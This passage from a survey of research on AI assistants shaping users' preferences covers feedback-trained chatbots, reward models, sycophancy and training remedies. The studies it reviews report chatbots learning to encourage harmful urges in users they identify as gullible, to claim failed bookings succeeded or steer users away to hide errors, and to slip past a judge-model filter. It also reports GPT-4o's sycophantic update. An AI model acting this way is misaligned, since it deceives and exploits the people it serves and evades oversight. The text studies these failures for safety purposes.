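As before, w is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting version. Suppose the starting version agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point more than a correction. The trained assistant then agrees 54% of the time with w at 1, and 76% of the time with w at 0.5. If the starting version had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to 3% with w at 1, and 7% with w at 0.5. An assistant that already corrects people reliably is therefore much harder to train into agreeing with false claims.

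The average score can be a poor guide to what training will do. Suppose corrections all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is particularly charming and scores 4, so agreeing answers average 0.4. With a heavy penalty (w = 4), agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With a lighter penalty (w = 1), it rises to 50%, because strong optimisation favours the few answers with the highest scores. A developer who checked after light training would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy.

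Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the people who compare answers. If raters favour agreement, the reward model will too, and training the assistant on that model amplifies the bias but doesn't create it. In their experiments, the reward model often gave agreement higher scores, and this predicted which way the assistant's behaviour would move.

### Simulated viewers

Researchers first studied the influence incentive in recommender systems. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that maximised its total reward. It learned to polarise its viewers with early recommendations so that it could cater to their polarised tastes later.

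These simulations showed that ordinary training can produce a manipulative strategy without anyone suggesting it. They couldn't show that real viewers are as easy to change, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated viewers changed. The strategy requires a system that plans ahead, as Bob's conversion did.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a deployed video recommender on a reward model with training it on user feedback. The developers expected user feedback to reduce reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward, because such feedback directly reflects what users prefer. In a live test, watch time rose by 0.61% with user feedback and by 0.54% with the reward model. Using real feedback removes the reward model's own errors, but it doesn't solve the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where watch time also rises if viewers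 keep watching on impulse.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the founding experiment on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

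| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
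| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A language model also played the users and rated each reply from their point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had rarely behaved badly outside some of the action-advice conversations. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

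In the booking setting, the chatbot might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That reply contains no false statement, but it lets the chatbot avoid admitting the error, and users tended to rate such admissions badly.

Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, which would change the raters more deeply and for longer. Their simulated users had fixed tastes, so the response slope was zero. The experiment therefore shows an assistant exploiting weaknesses that its raters already had. If real users also come to want more encouragement as they receive it, the reward for giving it will grow with each round.

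### Singling out a vulnerable 2%

Most people with a gambling problem would not reward a chatbot for telling them to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of users. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the chatbot's notes described them as gullible or overdependent on it. The other users rewarded sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

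In one comparison, from a version with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take some to get through the week. The chatbot told him to go ahead when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but proposed other ways of coping when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family.

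Recognising gameable users matters so much because harmful encouragement lowers the ratings a chatbot gets from everyone else. Suppose this encouragement gains 2 rating points from a gameable user and loses 4 from anyone else. It then raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is more than two in three. That chance is 2% when the chatbot has no information about its users, so it would never encourage anyone. If it has good clues, it can identify a few gameable users with near certainty and raise its expected rating by encouraging them.

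The clues a chatbot uses to identify gameable users can be arbitrary. In one follow-up experiment, the notes about users differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red but not those who liked blue. In another, both kinds of users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Both experiments used equal numbers of the two kinds, which makes gameable users easier to find than when they are only 2% of users. Still, the results suggest that removing words such as "gullible" from an assistant's memory would not protect users for long.

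### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing conversations from standard safety datasets into every round of training. This barely helped in therapy conversations, even when the safety data made up up to three quarters of the training data. It improved the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

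They also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political question settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

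In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, and the judge often did not flag this, although the researchers had told the judge that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. Users might never notice this kind of steering, whereas they would eventually have found out that a booking had failed.

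### How far the simulations carry over

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, people who take up a harmful habit have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does, and that it can emerge even if only a small minority of real users rate harmful behaviour highly. Users may do so because they like validation, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the chatbot did.

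That reply is partly convincing, since some real users surely do reward harmful encouragement. But training can pick up this minority's ratings only if they are consistent enough, and the researchers' instructions made the simulated users far more consistent than real people are likely to be. The other signals that large developers train on may also count against the harmful replies.

The experiment's data selection may also have strengthened the effect. Each round sampled 160 conversations per setting and kept the ten highest-rated as positive examples. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations come from them. If those three got the highest ratings, they would make up 30% of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can overrepresent a minority in a similar way, because they come mostly from people with strong feelings.

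Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, because deploying a chatbot that might encourage drug use would be unethical and expensive. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF taught language models to mislead human evaluators about answers to factual and coding questions. They think this study understates what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about its annotator and can't tailor its answer to that person. The study supports the claim that training can teach a model to mislead real people, but wrongly approving code is very different from changing one's behaviour, for example by taking up smoking.

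The closest replication gave mixed results. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out booking assistance. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others, and compared this with the model's size:

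| Setting | Correlation between size and exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk but more in the other two settings. In therapy talk, larger models found replies that earned high ratings without encouraging the harmful urge, perhaps by being warmer or more personal. Further tests traced the difference to features of the settings, including whether the chatbot was cast as a therapist and whether it had to infer who was gameable. The 11 models come from only five families, and all are small and old by current standards. The correlations are a weak basis for predicting what a frontier model would do, but they show that making models larger doesn't reliably solve the problem.

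The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues selected the best conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could influence training if it earned a very high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces replies the model already gives fairly often. They argue that this preserves some of the protection from earlier safety training. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users are more like the data Williams and colleagues used, because users normally see and rate only one reply to a message.

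Real users can also lose patience with the assistant, which the simulated ones mostly couldn't do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of sycophancy and finds that some people who notice it stop having conversations with the assistant and use it only for practical tasks. This protects them, but it also means that ratings of personal advice no longer include their disapproval.

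### What users of Claude rate highly

The best evidence from a deployed product comes from Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds. Claude might lead someone to false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might replace the person's own moral judgement, for example by declaring their partner "toxic". Or it might take over a decision that depends on the person's values, for example by writing every message in a courtship.

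A language model screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and a stronger model graded the remaining ones on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

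Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't really theirs. The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that people punish bad advice once they discover the consequences, because the result is partly true by definition. The grader often relied on users' regret to identify actions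 that went against their values, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". People who have just said they regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative because they don't depend on regret in this way. Someone who believes a false reply has no reason to mark it down, so their rating measures how convincing the reply was. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, describes reports of delusional conversations in which users took ordinary supportive language as evidence that the assistant agreed with them.

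None of this shows that Claude gets better ratings *because* it disempowers people. Suppose someone asks whether their partner is lying, Claude says yes, and the person clicks thumbs-up. They might have been just as pleased with a kind reply saying that Claude couldn't know. The effect on training depends on how the same person would have rated a different reply to the same message, but the data contain only the reply Claude gave. The rating also covers the whole conversation, so the person may have liked some other part of it.

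Timing could also account for some of the difference, because flagged conversations are compared with an overall average. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% to 83.7%, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential also rose. For example, 75% of ratings might be positive and 2% of conversations flagged in the first half of a period, rising to 83% and 6% in the second half. Flagged conversations would then average 81% positive ratings over the whole period, against 79% for all conversations, even if they were rated the same as others within each half.

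Sharma and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison when they tested a standard preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 possible replies to each. From larger and larger sets of these replies, they picked the one the preference model scored highest. If the model had strongly favoured disempowering replies, they would have been picked more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. The raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might suggest a strong preference for disempowering replies, but this preference model neither strongly favoured nor discouraged them.

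Some of the replies that count as disempowering in this test are fairly harmless. In one example, an exhausted user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide what they should do next. Both replies tell the user to eat something. The preference model gives 0.84 to the reply labelled disempowering, which phrases this as an order, and −0.14 to the other, which hands the decision back. Many people would share that preference, since the user asked for a decision. The replies that confirm users' delusions are a much stronger reason to worry about user ratings than replies like this one.

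### Which feedback is easiest to game

The booking chatbot could lie because users rated it before they found out that they had no ticket. The therapy chatbot could profit from a user's weakness because that same user supplied the rating. Feedback is easiest to game when people give it immediately, without seeing the consequences, and are themselves the ones the assistant is influencing. Common kinds of feedback differ on these points:

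| Feedback | Immediate? | Consequences hidden? | From the person influenced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's thumbs-up for personal advice | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Annotator's comparison of two answers | Yes | Usually | Usually not |
| User's rating after the outcome | No | Less often | Yes |
| Automatic test of the assistant's code | Yes | No | No |

A thumbs-up for personal advice has all three weaknesses. The controlled studies in "Measuring how much an assistant changes its users" show that people often like agreeable replies, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 ("Testing before release and monitoring afterwards") shows that the risk extends beyond simulations. Annotators who chat with the assistant themselves lose the advantage of being unknown to it, because the conversation gives it clues about them.

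Delaying a rating helps only if the user sees the consequences of the response before giving it. Someone whom the assistant has persuaded that the neighbours are spies may be even more certain a month later. Immediate ratings do little harm when the result is visible at once, so a programmer's thumbs-up for code that has just run is much better evidence than the same person's immediate thumbs-up for advice about a marriage.

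## Changing the data and the training objective

Developers can weaken the feedback loop between an assistant and its users in two ways. They can train on some feedback that the assistant hasn't influenced, which changes the preferences it learns to serve. They can also change the training objective so that the assistant no longer increases its reward by altering what people want.

### Feedback from people the assistant has not changed

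Reference data is training data whose content does not depend on the model now deployed. One example is a survey of people who have never used the assistant, who in the running example want 30% of replies to validate them. Retraining on current users alone ends at 60%. Suppose that in every round the developers take half of their feedback from current users and half from unexposed people. The setting s stops moving when

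s = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (30 + 0.5s)

This gives s = 30 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 40%. At that setting, unexposed people want 30% and current users want 50%, so it is 10 points off for both groups.

Only half of the feedback now responds to the assistant, which halves the effective response slope. If m is the share of feedback from current users, retraining ends at 30 / (1 − m × slope). Retraining ends at the maximum if this value exceeds 100%, or if m × slope is 1 or more.

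| Feedback from unexposed people | End point, slope 0.5 | End point, slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 25% | 48% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 75% |
| 75% | 34% | 43% |

A small share of reference data therefore helps little. A half share is enough to keep the assistant away from the maximum at a slope of 1.2. It also stops the swings at a slope of −1.2, where the setting now settles at 19% instead of alternating between 0% and 30%. Developers can use a survey from before the release for this share, provided they give it the same weight in every round.

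### A model and its users drifting together

Wei and colleagues studied reference data for generative models, such as image generators, that developers retrain on the outputs users select. As described earlier, users' preferences in this theory move part of the way towards the model's average output in each round. The model changes too:

new share of x = (1 − η) × reference share of x + η × old share of x × selection factor of x

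Here x is a kind of output and η is the fraction of the training data that users selected from the model's own outputs. If users choose among very many candidates, the selection factor is exp(τ × score of x) divided by the average of exp(τ × score) over all outputs. The score measures how well x fits users' current preferences, and τ measures how strongly users favour outputs with higher scores.

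Suppose a model gives validating and challenging replies equally often, and the selection factor for validating replies is 1.65 times that for challenging ones. With no reference data, validating replies make up 62% of the output after one round, 73% after two and 99% after ten, even if nobody's preferences change. If half of the training data is instead reference data with a fixed, even mix of both, the share of validating replies settles at about 61%.

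Wei and colleagues prove that with no reference data, the system can lock in on any single output, which is then the only one the model produces and users want. Which output it locks in on depends on where the system starts. But their proof that the system reaches such a state covers only models that are already close to it. For kinds of output with no features in common, the proof requires that one kind already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces.

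With enough reference data, the system instead has a single end point, which it reaches from any start. The proof requires that

η × (L₁ + 2 × L₂) < 1

where L₁ = 2 exp(2τ) × (2 + exp(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τ × exp(4τ). These constants limit how strongly the selected data can respond to the model's current outputs and to users' preferences. They grow very fast. At τ = 1, at least 99.7% of the training data must be reference data. At τ = 5, the value in most of the experiments, users' selections could make up only about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants describe the worst case, so the evidence that a practical amount of reference data works has to come from their experiments.

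In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers retrained the generator on them. When the users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs, in equal numbers from ten categories, made up 90% of the training data, both runs stayed close to an even mix. When they made up half, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, behaved similarly over ten rounds of writing news, though less smoothly.

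Most settings had only one run, but three repeats of one image experiment ended with 58.3% to 59.0% airplanes, so luck is probably not the main worry. The larger problem is that a formula simulated the users, and it moved their preferences only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, or at most 18% over 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues themselves attribute the changes in output to the mixing rate, not to changes in preferences. The experiments therefore show what happens when users with nearly fixed preferences keep selecting the training data. Raising the adaptation rate to 30% per round made the share of airplanes grow more slowly, because users were at first drawn towards the varied pictures the model was still producing.

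Developers can also choose what the reference data contains. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when half of the training data was an even mix of photographs. A mix weighted heavily towards those four met the target even though it made up only a third of the training data. A developer could do the same by oversampling people who want criticism, but would then be deciding in advance how much criticism the assistant should give.

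### Pooling feedback when users sort themselves

Reference data addresses changes in people who keep using an assistant, but feedback also changes when people choose different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which American Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains on its own users' feedback, the assistants could become more different and attract still more distinct audiences.

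To test the training step, the researchers trained two copies of the same language model, one on feedback that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90% Republican. The feedback came from simulated users, who each preferred whichever answer had most support in their party in Pew Research Center surveys. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly. They disagreed on 12% to 41% of them, depending on the model. For each of three models, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback in all five runs.

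Pooling replaces some of each copy's own feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback pooled | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row reports one run on a model with half a billion parameters. Elsewhere in the study, a run with the same settings as the first row but a different random seed gave 26.9%. Chance could therefore explain some of the individual steps, but it could hardly explain the fall from 31.9% to 3.8%. At full pooling both copies drew on the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably random variation. Collecting more feedback from the same audience increased disagreement, from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50.

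Pooling feedback across assistants can recover the preferences of users who have left one of them. In the earlier example, 25 users who wanted little validation abandoned an assistant, and the average preference among the rest rose from 30% to 37%. If the developers could add feedback from the assistant those 25 switched to, the average would return to 30%. But pooling doesn't correct a drift that all assistants share. Suppose one assistant validates 20% of the time and another 80%. With a slope of 0.5, their users want 40% and 70%. If both companies repeatedly train on the pooled average, which starts at 55%, both assistants end up validating 60% of the time, as a single assistant would.

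Companies also have reasons not to share feedback, because sharing it would reveal how their products work and let competitors copy them. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits, perhaps with help from governments. Somebody would still have to decide which groups the shared data represents and how to weigh minorities against majorities.

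### Finding unexposed people

As more people use AI, the remaining non-users become less typical. If they want only 20% validation, the half-and-half mix settles at 33% instead of 40%, and the difference comes from who the non-users are, not from undoing the assistant's influence. New users of one assistant may be easier to recruit, but many of them will have used another. An archived survey avoids both problems. But it misses later changes that AI didn't cause, and its respondents never saw the kinds of answers that newer models give.

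People need only be unexposed to the behaviour in question, even if they use AI for other things. In the 28-day study by Shi and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for non-personal topics hardly changed whom they would confide in. Someone who uses an assistant only for spreadsheets might therefore be a reasonable judge of its personal advice, though people who avoid discussing personal matters with AI may have had different tastes to begin with.

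Developers can also estimate what unexposed people would want without finding any. In the experiment described in "Measuring how much an assistant changes its users", randomly assigned groups who got 20% and 60% validation came to want 40% and 60% respectively. A straight line through those two points reaches 30% at zero exposure. With 100 people in each group, the 95% range for that estimate is about 24% to 36%. The method assumes that the response is a straight line, which Kirk and colleagues' results for warmth give some reason to doubt, and that participants have not absorbed a taste for validation elsewhere.

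Even ideal reference data would not remove the reward for manipulation, because many people like flattery the first time they hear it. The simulated users who rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use had fixed preferences, so feedback from new users of the same kind would have trained it to do the same. Filtering out the worst conversations didn't reliably help in that case either, which is a reason to consider changing the training objective.

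### Shortening the planning horizon

The system lost 100 points at first by converting Bob and gained only later. A system that optimizes only the reward for its next action has no incentive to convert him. This short horizon is attractive because developers can impose it without knowing how preferences change.

Training a system to maximise only its next reward prevents manipulation only if the manipulation lowers that reward. If the first conspiracy theory had earned +1, even a one-step system would have shown it. People usually reward flattery straight away, so such a system can learn to flatter them. Any lasting change in their tastes is then a side effect that the system didn't need to plan.

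A step may also be long enough for manipulation to be rewarded within it. If users rate a whole conversation, the assistant can use the early turns to change their minds. The booking chatbot did something similar when it talked people out of trips it couldn't book.

Developers can restore the long horizon by accident. If they periodically keep whichever version has the best record of user engagement, they favour versions that changed users earlier in ways that later raised engagement. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated a recommender with this kind of selection and tested a remedy proposed by Krueger and colleagues, which was to move each system to a different group of users at every step so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. Swapping groups at first reduced the drift in users' preferences but eventually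 increased it. It made the recommendations more accurate, and the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw most.

Short horizons also rule out influence that people want. A tutor's hard question may annoy a student today but leave them grateful a month later, and a system with a one-step horizon would never ask it.

### Penalising predicted shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to predict how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it, and to penalise those changes during training. The method has four steps:

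1. Train a model to estimate users' preferences from records of what they saw and chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that turns preferences into choices, and fit the model so that the recorded choices come out as likely.
2. Simulate these users with the new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, simulates a choice, adds it to the record and repeats.
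3. Choose the shifts to treat as safe. The researchers use two baselines: no change from users' initial preferences, and the changes that random recommendations would produce.
4. Train the recommender on a sum of scores, so that the items users choose have to look good by the baseline preferences as well as the current ones.

score = value by current preferences + a × value by initial preferences + b × value by preferences under random recommendations

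The weights a and b were both 1 in the tests. In the running example, let dissatisfaction again be the square of the gap between what people want and what they get. If the preferences in both baselines are 30%, the best setting is 33% instead of 60%. But an assistant that chose its replies at random would validate half the time, and its users would come to want 55%. Using 55% in the third term makes the best setting 44%. Exposure to random replies also changes preferences, so random behaviour isn't a neutral baseline, and the choice between baselines is partly ethical ("Deciding which preferences should count").

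The test used 1,000 simulated users. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could earn more by moving people towards those tastes. They compared short-horizon systems with ones that planned ahead:

| System | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
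| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it made recommendations that users would originally have disliked. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon system did best by both baselines, though it lost about 30% of its engagement. It did better than the short-horizon system with the same penalty, presumably because avoiding a future shift also requires planning ahead. So if developers add a penalty, shortening the horizon as well may make the result worse.

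The table assumes that the developers know exactly how users change. When the researchers instead relied on a model learned from the records, the penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.5 against 3.4 for the unpenalised system. The learned model ranked the two correctly and its prediction for the penalised system was nearly right, but it predicted 7.2 for the unpenalised one, more than twice the true figure. This is worrying for a developer because the model was less accurate about the system that did more harm.

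These users followed a formula, and the recommender could choose among only six mixes of content. An assistant can write almost anything, and people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, so learning how they would respond to a new assistant would take much more data. The penalty also applies to every departure from the baselines, so an assistant that uses good evidence to persuade someone that exercise is worth the trouble is penalized as much as one that wears them down.

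### Ignoring the route through preferences

A penalty gives the system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they were. Farquhar and colleagues want it to have no incentive either to change those preferences or to preserve them. A reply can raise the reward because it suits the user, or because it changes the user so that later replies suit them better. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect.

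To build one, developers mark users' preferences as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then choose a default behaviour, predict how preferences would develop under it, and score each possible action as if they had developed that way, whatever the action actually does to them. If the default is to show Bob nothing, he continues to dislike conspiracy theories, so each one scores −100 and the AI has no incentive to convert him.

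Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and scored every action as if the person were still on the path. The system then took the long way round. In a version where it sometimes acted at random and pushed the person in by accident, it took the short path afterwards. It would not move the person deliberately, but it used the opening once it existed. (It also made no attempt to get the person out, since nothing in the objective rewarded that.)

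This flexibility lets an assistant keep up when people change for other reasons, but it also fails to prevent drift. Suppose the developers in the running example restart the prediction from users' current preferences at every release, with a default that leaves those preferences unchanged. The setting will then climb to 60%, as it does under ordinary retraining. To prevent this, they would have to keep the original preferences as the baseline, and the assistant would ignore all later changes, whatever their cause.

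The recommender simulation had a similar result. In 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Simulated users become more interested in anything they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing a system's motive to influence people protects them only if any influence it has without that motive is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, this condition fails because the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalise them. They think stability is hard to prove in general.

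The objective is also hard to calculate, because developers need to know how a user would have reacted to a series of replies if those replies had not affected the user's preferences. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions, because a real user reacts to later replies with preferences that earlier ones may have changed. Simulations can provide an estimate, but its accuracy depends on how well they model people.

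Developers already use a simple version of the idea when they train an assistant against a frozen reward model. Nothing the assistant does during that round can change how the model scores replies, so the assistant gains nothing by influencing people. This protection lasts until the developers collect new feedback. It also fails if the frozen model already overrates replies that had swayed the people who judged them.

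### Learning that the assistant cannot influence

Some systems keep learning what people want while acting on what they have learned so far. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is just a way of choosing the easier goal. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change what it will conclude on average.

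Preventing rigging does not stop a program from switching to an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to earn a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward for losing. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable, but the program reverses the rule every time because losing is easier.

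The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right goal depends only on facts that the learner cannot change:

P(goal | what happened) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | what happened)

For example, if the parents always agree, the child learns a fact about the family by asking either one and cannot influence the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues show that developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. A system told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the system is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on. An assistant built this way would serve the preferences its users would have had without it, and would treat their actual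 feedback only as evidence about those preferences.

The researchers tested the construction in a small grid where a simulated robot could ask either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner never asked. Staying uncertain let it count half of the banker's reward, so it went straight for the money, which was worth 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 under the correct goal. The counterfactual learner fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. A deployed assistant could make the ordinary learner's mistake by avoiding a clarifying question whose answer would make its task harder.

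*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares the counterfactual approach with inferring people's true preferences directly from their feedback. Direct inference needs a correct account of how feedback relates to preferences. Developers have to supply that account, because nobody observes the true preferences that could correct it. The method also assumes that people have one fixed preference. In the running example, it might treat 30% and 45% as two noisy measurements of the same number and estimate 37.5%, although both were accurate when people gave them. The counterfactual approach doesn't assume a fixed preference, but it has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred.

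Both approaches remove the reason to push people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, but the system still has a reason to find out more about what people want. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate them forcefully. It might also ignore a genuine correction that it mistakes for uninformative feedback.

The main practical obstacle is that developers must decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who retrain on new ratings modify theirs all the time, often for good reasons, such as correcting a mistake in what they asked for. They would have to give up some of their freedom to make such changes to get the guarantee.

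### Choosing among the methods

All of these tests used simulated users, so none shows how well a method would work on real people whose preferences change. Reference data is the easiest method to start with because it requires a survey rather than a theory of how people change. Developers who have measured the response slope can also estimate how reference data will affect the end point. But this method leaves the influence incentive in place, so systems that plan over long conversations or learn directly from users' reactions also need a different training objective. For these systems, I expect a shift penalty to be more useful than a short horizon if developers can predict shifts reasonably well.

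| Method | What developers need to know | Change it addresses | Useful influence it also blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | What comparable unexposed people want | Drift in current users' preferences | Part of what users have learned from the assistant |
| Pooling across assistants | What other assistants' users want | Users leaving or sorting themselves | Adaptation to an audience with different needs |
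| Short horizon | When influence starts to pay | Influence that costs now and pays later | Teaching and advice that pay off slowly |
| Shift penalty | How users would change under the new system and under the baseline | Any predicted departure from the baseline | Learning that would not happen under the baseline |
| Path-specific objective | How users would react if their preferences had followed the default | Influence for the sake of later reward, but not side effects | Deliberately helping people to change what they want |
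| Uninfluenceable learning | What users would have said without the assistant | Steering or avoiding feedback to get an easier goal | Serving good preferences that people acquired from the assistant |

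## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

None of the training methods above reliably stops an assistant from learning to please users at their expense, so developers also have to test each new version and monitor how it affects people after release. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed several kinds of test but was still sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing a version that was supposed to have a better personality. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

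The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Changes that look harmless separately can add up. As a hypothetical example, if training scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one and three changes each cut that lead by 0.4, the honest reply stays ahead after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three.

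OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

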